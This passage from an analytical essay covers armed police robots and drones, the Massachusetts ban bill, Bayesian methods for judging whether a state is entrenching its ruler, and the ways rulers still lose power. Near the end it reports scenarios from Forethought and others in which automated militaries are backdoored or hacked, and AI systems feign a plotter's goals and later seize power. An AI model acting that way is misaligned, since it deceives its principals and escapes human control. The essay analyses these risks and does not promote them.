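Without the disclosure law, San Francisco's police might have kept the same robots and improvised in an emergency, as Dallas did, and no vote would have taken place. Har and Lauer found that only San Francisco and Oakland had publicly discussed such uses of robots as part of the disclosure process. Laws like this one therefore raise alarms in open countries that would not arise under a secretive government with the same equipment. An observer who compares countries by counting news stories will overestimate the danger in the open ones.

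### School drones and a Massachusetts ban

Four years after Axon's retreat, Campus Guardian Angel planned trials of a similar idea in schools in Georgia and Florida for the autumn of 2026. Its drones are supposed to swarm around a gunman, distract him, crash into him or shoot irritants at him. EFF objects that the drones could easily hurt bystanders, and that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone may hit people fleeing behind it. There is little reason yet to think the drones would stop a real attack, because public demonstrations mostly show them flying into stationary mannequins.

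Massachusetts went in the opposite direction with H.5444, a bill to ban armed robots. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) records that the House passed it by 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026. Its supporters talked mainly about private attackers. According to Athol Daily News, the Judiciary Committee's chairman cited a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to attack an electrical substation with a drone bomb. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* reports that Boston Dynamics and two industry groups had testified for the Senate version.

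Under the bill, a citizen who arms a robot would go to prison for at least 18 months, while soldiers are exempt and the police are partly exempt. These terms might alarm someone who read only a summary, because a ruler who wanted to keep armed machines for himself might write a similar bill.

The text of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) is more reassuring about the police. They could use an armed robot to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to train for such work. None of these uses includes force against a person. The bill counts irritants as weapons, so police could not gas a crowd from a drone, and it forbids anyone from using a robot to restrain a person. Police would also have to file quarterly reports on every use of an armed robot. Athol Daily News and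 Mintz both say the exemption covers imminent threats, but neither mentions that it is limited to property in those cases.

H.5444 seems to have stalled in the Senate. On 2 September, after the usual deadline of 31 July, it was still in the Senate Ways and Means Committee (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*, 2026). New rules let lawmakers hold later formal sessions for bills in a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026), but H.5444 had not reached that stage. The bill will lapse unless the Senate acts before the legislature's term ends in early January 2027, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024) did in the previous session.

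### How these cases differ from entrenchment

Almost all of these machines were meant for use against one armed attacker, not a crowd, and that is probably the most important fact about them. Police may hang back from a school shooter out of fear, as they did for more than an hour in Uvalde, but they are very unlikely to do so out of sympathy for him. A machine that goes in first removes a kind of refusal that nobody wants to keep. Gas drones over a political march are different because they could replace officers who might refuse to act out of sympathy for the marchers.

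No city replaced its riot police with a robot dog, either, and a single bomb robot could not have done their work. None of these cases would leave unexplained hours in the staffing test.

Open debate is a less reliable guide. Dallas had no debate beforehand because police improvised the weapon during a siege. A ruler who controls parliament could also stage a debate, so checking whether objectors ever win is more useful. They won within days or months in New York and San Francisco and at Axon. Soon after activists noticed a New Orleans police manual that allowed armed drones, the police withdrew it.

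The reversals have held so far where weapons are concerned. New York's robot dog returned after two years, but unarmed. Axon still talks about Taser drones as a future product, and San Francisco has not publicly restored its policy on killer robots. A government that drops an armed system after protests and quietly buys it again a year later would be much more worrying.

A product being on sale is a weak sign that police will adopt it. The criminologist Michael White told Har and Lauer that companies had made specialized claymore mines for ending standoffs, but police departments didn't want them.

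The absence of a ban on armed police robots is also a weak warning sign, because a legislature or governor can have ordinary reasons for leaving police this option. North Dakota has allowed police drones with Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets since 2015. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on armed robots that both chambers had passed unanimously, because he thought it would block some beneficial police uses. The Conversation's *Armed police drones* suggests that less-lethal force from the air could reduce the number of people police shoot. When the article appeared, police shootings had killed 779 people in the United States so far that year.

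This evidence comes from a handful of famous cases in one country, so it can't be used to reliably estimate specificity. That would require counting armed-robot purchases in many countries, including purchases that caused no controversy, and judging which of those countries were entrenching their rulers.

### A later ruler inherits the machines

EFF's case against armed police robots rests on what it calls mission creep, in which police get a tool for rare emergencies and gradually use it for ordinary work. The argument does not depend on today's mayors or police chiefs having bad intentions. EFF's examples include military-grade Predator drones flying over protests and police drones passing an activist's window. Surveillance balloons have also moved from the military to domestic use. If schools get used to drones that spray irritants, a city council may find it much less shocking to use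 them on rioters.

A stronger form of the argument concerns who will own the machines later. Launchpads, trained pilots, supply contracts and permissive rules can remain after officials leave. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in each four-year term that voters elect a leader who will try to hold on to power by force. A city that buys armed drones with good intentions, and keeps replacing them as they wear out, would then have about a 10 percent chance over five terms of owning them when such a leader takes office. An alarm about the state's capabilities could therefore be true even though an alarm about the present buyer's intentions would be false.

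The arithmetic seems right to me, though the 2 percent is invented. It explains why showing that a police chief is harmless doesn't settle the matter.

The argument is weaker where the machines wear out and nobody renews them, since a later ruler would inherit only scrap.

What he could do with his inheritance also varies a great deal.

| Machines | What a later ruler would inherit | What he would still need to use them on crowds |
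|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot | A slow remote-controlled machine and a precedent | Almost everything |
| New York's robot dogs | Two unarmed robots and people trained to operate them | Weapons, many more robots, and a way around the maker's ban |
| School irritant drones | Drones that already carry a less-lethal weapon | Many more drones, and control of the company or its equipment |
| Police first-responder drones | Launchpads, pilots and many unarmed drones | Gas, release mechanisms, new rules and command over local police |

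Armed police robots are the most notorious of these machines, but they would be the least useful to a ruler. Unarmed fleets are growing much faster, as Lipton (2026) describes in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. San Francisco banned robots that kill, but its police began flying drones regularly about two years ago. Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that this use has since gone beyond the written policy and escaped local and state oversight.

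There are good replies to the argument from inheritance. Albania's police used gas drones in Tirana without years of public experiments with robot dogs, so a government that wants such machines may not need to inherit them. American police drones belong to thousands of separate agencies, and a president who wanted to use them together would need the cooperation of many police chiefs, who could refuse. A city that gives up a useful machine also loses its benefits immediately, and an officer might die as a result, while the ruler it is guarding against may never take power.

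But a ruler who inherits drones and trained pilots may need only a few weeks to add gas and change the rules. If he first had to spend a year buying the drones and training the pilots, a six-week uprising would be over before he was ready.

That is a reason to restrict purchases as well as uses. A later ruler can quickly repeal a rule about use, but he can't use a machine that nobody bought. In June 2026 EFF asked for bans that cover both drones and ground robots, rule out every kind of bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray and Tasers, and stop cities from buying armed machines. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which EFF published on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) writes that many lawmakers and residents are realizing that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots.

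Liliana Bakhtiari, an Atlanta city council member, has proposed forbidding the city to buy or accept weaponized AI systems, WSB-TV reports. The city has no plans to get any, but she expects military technology to reach local police eventually. The word "accept" is useful because it would also cover equipment donated by another government.

Proposals elsewhere differ on whom they would restrict. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts New York's bill, which exempts police, with one in Montana that would bar everyone, including local police. The Massachusetts bill would restrict the police but exempt the National Guard and the US Defense Department. There are legitimate military reasons for the military exemption, but if the police refused to clear a square, a governor or president would send soldiers.

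## Combining the signs into a judgement

Suppose a country's police have bought drones that release gas, riot officers are leaving, and a new unit reports directly to the president. An observer still has to decide how worried to be. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they try to tell from speeches and troop movements whether a war is coming, and the observer can borrow a method that CIA analysts have described for it.

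The method needs a question with a definite answer. Schweitzer explains in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that the possible answers must be mutually exclusive and should usually refer to a period of time. A suitable question is whether, within two years, the state will have replaced the people in at least one human chokepoint and made its ruler harder to remove. This is better than "Is this regime entrenching itself?", which is too loose. Below, an "entrenching state" means one where the answer to the two-year question is yes.

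### Likelihood ratios

A sign's likelihood ratio determines how far it should move the estimate. The ratio is how often the sign appears in entrenching states divided by how often it appears in others. Even an alarming sign should not change the estimate if it is equally common in both, which gives a ratio of 1.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick writes the theorem as R = P × L, where P is the odds before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio, and R is the odds afterwards. An analyst using it judges how well each new item fits war and how well it fits peace, without having to decide each time whether war is coming. Zlotnick mentions research suggesting that people are better at judging single items than at combining many.

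The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 states (2 percent) are entrenching.

- Police fly camera drones over protests in 90 percent of the entrenching states and 40 percent of the others. That makes 18 entrenching states and 392 others, so an observer who sees this sign should raise the estimate from 2 percent to about 4 percent.
- Police arm machines for use on crowds, and cut the officers who used to face those crowds, in 50 percent of the entrenching states and 2 percent of the others. That makes 10 entrenching states and about 20 others, so this sign alone raises the estimate from 2 percent to about 34 percent.
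- If the two signs are independent, 9 entrenching states and about 8 others show both, and the estimate is about 53 percent.

"Independent" means having one sign makes the other no more likely within each group of states. That is doubtful here, because a force that gases crowds from drones almost certainly films them from drones too. If every state with the second sign also had the first, the estimate would stay at 34 percent. If, among states with the second sign, 95 percent of the entrenching ones and 80 percent of the others also had the first, the estimate would be about 38 percent.

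The starting probability matters just as much. If both signs are present and fully independent, a starting probability of 0.5 percent rises to 22 percent, and one of 5 percent rises to 75 percent. Nobody has a reliable count of entrenching states, so it makes sense to try several starting probabilities and report the range of results.

Ignoring the starting figure would be worse. Dhami et al. (2019) criticize a popular intelligence technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, for giving no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs. The technique tallies the evidence against each hypothesis, and its results can go wrong when one hypothesis starts out much more likely than the others, as happens here with entrenchment starting at 2 percent.

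### Signs from weak to strong

The percentages in this table are also invented. They show roughly how much the signs differ, and an observer should replace them with better estimates where possible.

| Sign | Entrenching states that show it | Other states that show it | Likelihood ratio | Raises 2% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police openly buy unarmed drones | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Police fly camera drones over protests | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 4% |
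| The government drops a rule that a second person must approve armed machines | 30% | 5% | 6 | 11% |
| The government secretly buys machines that can gas crowds | 40% | 5% | 8 | 14% |
| Police arm machines for use on crowds and cut the officers who faced them | 50% | 2% | 25 | 34% |
| The ruler disarms his bodyguards and relies on armed machines | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 51% |
| Armed autonomous units answer directly to the ruler while he disbands the human units that did their work | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 80% |

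Even the last sign leaves some doubt, since a government might disband a brutal or mutinous unit for good reasons. Schweitzer warns against ever setting one of these percentages to zero, because no later evidence could then change the result.

Weak signs can add up. In Schweitzer's example, an Israeli minister says the economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks the minister would almost certainly say this if Israel were about to attack Syria (99 percent) but would probably say it anyway (80 percent), so the remark raises the estimated chance of an attack only from 10 to 12 percent. Five independent remarks like that would raise it to about 24 percent. This is useful if the remarks really are independent, but an observer who collects enough trivial signs can also become alarmed without good reason.

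### What would lower the estimate

Some signs are more common in states that aren't entrenching, so their ratio is below 1. Suppose a police force that has bought armed drones starts hiring riot officers again, which would happen in 10 percent of entrenching states and 50 percent of others. An estimate of 34 percent would then fall to about 9 percent. An observer should also lower the estimate if a court that has previously ruled against the ruler gets control of the machines' off-switch, or if a commander openly refuses an order and keeps his job.

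The absence of a sign can also be evidence, and the absence of a common sign can be more reassuring than the absence of a dramatic one. Using the invented figures above, if police don't fly camera drones over protests, the estimate falls from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent, because nearly every entrenching state would be flying them. If police haven't armed machines and cut officers, the estimate falls only to 1 percent, because half of the entrenching states wouldn't have done so either.

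This assumes that the observer would have noticed the sign. In a secretive country, an observer might discover armed machines only three times in ten. Finding none would reduce a probability of 2 percent to just 1.7 percent. Schweitzer addressed this by having analysts also rate the absence of other signs. They judged how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur and be seen.

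### A test with six analysts

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial of the method in September 1969, when some American intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within a month. Six CIA analysts initially put the chance of an attack at anywhere from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they gave a new estimate by intuition. They also rated how likely the week's events would have been if an attack was coming and if it was not, and a formula turned those ratings into a second estimate. They rated non-events as well, such as Moscow not having called up reservists.

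No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimates were lower than the intuitive ones and so were closer to the truth. This is weak evidence, because any method that simply lowered estimates would have done well that month. Schweitzer's office had the same problem, since none of the hostilities it studied broke out during the study periods.

The method's record of each analyst's ratings was probably more valuable. One analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking was irrelevant, while another took it as strong evidence against war. Anyone reading the ratings could see exactly where the two disagreed. Two people who disagree about whether a drone purchase matters could use the same kind of ratings to settle their dispute, or at least to see where they differ.

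### Counting one program twice

A ministry announces a drone purchase, a newspaper reports it, and a rights group cites the newspaper. An observer who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, will raise a 2 percent probability to 91 percent. Counting the purchase once raises it to only 14 percent. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, calls this error "false confirmation" and describes it as a constant hazard in a crisis, when many reports arrive from sources that only seem independent.

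A drone contract, a pilots' course and a new drone squad are harder to handle, because one decision may have produced all three. Schweitzer told analysts to rate only one item when they thought several overlapped. In Fisk's trial, a shared list merged two analysts' descriptions of the same diplomatic contact. An observer can group signs by the decision behind them and give each group a single ratio.

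Earlier evidence can also make a later sign less informative. Zlotnick imagines a large country that has threatened a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops, so the movement barely changes the odds. Similarly, an observer who already knows that a police force can't recruit should learn less from its next drone order.

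Laws and warnings need special care because they can change what happens next. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He was trying to make missiles less likely, which an analyst might have overlooked by raising the odds simply because such warnings are more common when missiles are coming. Similarly, a parliament's ban on armed police robots may show that somebody wanted the robots, but it may also make them less likely.

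### Old evidence, silence and false alarms

A government's promise not to arm its drones becomes weaker evidence as the years pass, because governments change their minds. Schweitzer's team dropped old ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. Replacing a police force is slow, so the span for judging it should probably be years rather than months.

People also judge a report partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. Some analysts doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles, and Zlotnick suggests this may have been because they thought Moscow wouldn't be so foolish. An observer who considers a government decent could likewise dismiss a leaked order for gas drones.

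A lack of new signs is often falsely reassuring. Grabo notes that new signs often become scarce shortly before an attack, because the visible preparations are finished. Governments also disguise what they are doing, as Russia did when it presented its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises (Hoover Institution, 2026). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six surveillance, policing and military AI systems, adds that fragmented systems, like centralized ones, can contribute to authoritarianism, but escape oversight because no single body runs them. Twenty small drone squads might therefore attract less attention than one large squad.

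Some people respond to this uncertainty by waiting for a sign that nobody could dispute. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of American military planners who argued for more than 90 minutes about what such a warning of war would look like, and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Assuming the worst is no better. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe, so warnings that had been correct when given looked false, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces before he attacked in May 1940. People will similarly stop listening to an observer who announces entrenchment after every robot purchase. But Grabo also argues that even a 10 percent estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the United States to disperse its fleet. An estimate of about 10 percent can justify precautions, and if nothing happens, it damages the observer's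 credibility less than announcing entrenchment would.

### Ways out that may not need a refusal

A high estimate of entrenchment does not mean the entrenchment is irreversible, because rulers also lose power in ways that don't obviously depend on their enforcers refusing orders.

| Way out | Does replacing the enforcers close it? | What else would have to happen to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A split in the elite | Largely, if the machines obey the ruler alone | He also stops needing ministers and officials |
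| Succession | No, because he will die | The machines pass to an heir or keep serving his goals |
| Elections | Partly; people can vote, but may be unable to enforce the result | He cancels or rigs the vote, or ignores it |
| Economic collapse | Partly; machines need no wages, but do need power and parts | AI does most of the work that pays for the state |
| Outside pressure | No, and imported machines can make it stronger | The state becomes self-sufficient or militarily dominant |
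| Failure or capture of the machines | No; automation creates this way out | Near-perfect security and reliability |

Several ways of removing a ruler depend on enforcers more than they seem to. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964, but the head of the KGB was on their side. If armed machines had obeyed only Khrushchev, he could have used them to arrest the people voting.

Elections also depend on enforcement when the loser refuses to leave. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to step down. He went into exile the next month, but only after West African troops had entered the country and his army chief had said that his soldiers wouldn't fight them. If Jammeh had had automated defenses that didn't rely on those soldiers, he might have stayed in power much longer.

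Rulers often survive economic collapse even now. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and Nicolás Maduro stayed in power throughout. When a collapse does bring a ruler down, unpaid soldiers and police may be part of the reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies have always depended on people, so systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, and that AI could remove this limit.

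Machines still cost money, though perhaps not much. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Running a thousand of them around the clock would cost about $158 million a year at $18 an hour, but less than $9 million at under $1 an hour, which even a nearly bankrupt government could probably afford.

Of the ways a dictatorship can end, succession is the hardest to block. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spain held free elections less than two years later. Forethought suggests that a ruler could leave behind AI systems that pursue his goals far into the future. If that worked, the regime would survive his death. Less capable systems might instead make the regime more likely to fall, because his heirs could fight over them.

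How much pressure outsiders can apply depends on the country. Foreign suppliers can put pressure on a small autocracy that imports its drones. Forethought worries instead about the country that leads in AI, because very rapid progress might make it so dominant that nobody outside would be strong enough to help against a coup there, and the coup could lead to control of the rest of the world.

Capturing the machines could remove a ruler without helping the people he rules. Forethought imagines an attacker hacking many military systems at once, disabling some and seizing the rest. The attacker would then control the same force that made the old ruler hard to remove. Forethought also considers AI systems that pretend to share a plotter's goals and might help him take power, then later seize it for themselves.

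The other ways a ruler can lose power matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ruler has a 7 percent chance of losing power each year, and 4 of those 7 percentage points come from routes that depend on enforcers refusing. He has an even chance of lasting about 10 years. If machines remove those 4 points, the figure rises to about 23 years. If automation also halves the remaining risk, it rises to about 46 years. The ruler is more entrenched in each case, but he can still be removed.

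An observer should estimate the chance of irreversibility separately from the chance of entrenchment. If the observer estimates from the signs that entrenchment is 53 percent likely, and that an entrenching state would have a 10 percent chance of also removing every other way to reverse it, the chance of irreversibility is about 5 percent.

### Would automation make rulers safer?

Forethought and Kulveit et al. think automation could be decisive because it would remove most ways of bringing down a ruler at the same time. These all depend on soldiers, workers, taxpayers or allies withdrawing support that the ruler needs.

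*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same case about loyal robot police and soldiers, but adds that automated militaries could also make coups against rulers more likely. Someone might take over these militaries through political subversion, a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack.

The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Secret police can't stop hackers and AI agents from operating across borders. A state can't frighten an autonomous agent with prison, and the agent has no real loyalty to the nation or the party. These states also depend on economic growth for their legitimacy, and AI could leave many of their citizens unemployed and angry.

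Veitch's points about punishment and loyalty apply best to AI agents that make their own plans. A gas drone doesn't need fear or loyalty to drop gas when its pilot presses a button. A ruler doesn't need loyalty from autonomous machines either if they reliably do what he wants, so what matters is whether he can make them reliable and keep others from changing them. Angry citizens endanger him only if they can act on their anger, which he would buy the machines to prevent.

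The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar argument about capture in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He thinks dictatorships are far more vulnerable than the United States, where an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. This seems plausible, but a dictator who replaced his riot police with simple remote-controlled machines wouldn't run that risk.

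*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) focuses on surveillance. A ruler who uses AI to find opponents has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Setting the bar low means harassing innocent people and making enemies, but raising it means missing real opponents. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

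Their claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would wrongly flag only about ten people. Their other reasons are harder to dismiss. People change their behavior to avoid detection, and local officials doctor the data to please their superiors.

China's pandemic health codes show how automated control can provoke the unrest it is supposed to prevent. Phone apps gave people a color code that determined whether they could travel. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting. Grievances about such controls fed the nationwide protests that November, and the government dropped many restrictions in December. But it also detained some protesters, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

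Iran is Anastasopoulos and Lian's most important case. AI cameras failed to make women obey the dress code, and they didn't stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The two write that the regime survived through live ammunition, foreign militias and killings that may have exceeded 30,000. This is good evidence that surveillance AI could not save a ruler by itself. It is much weaker evidence that armed machines couldn't, because the regime still needed people willing to shoot, and armed machines could do that work.

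The two sides are therefore partly talking about different machines and enemies. A ruler could become safer from crowds but less safe from hackers, engineers and rivals who have the password. He may be in most danger halfway through automating, when he has dismissed or insulted his human units but his machines can't yet hold the capital without them.
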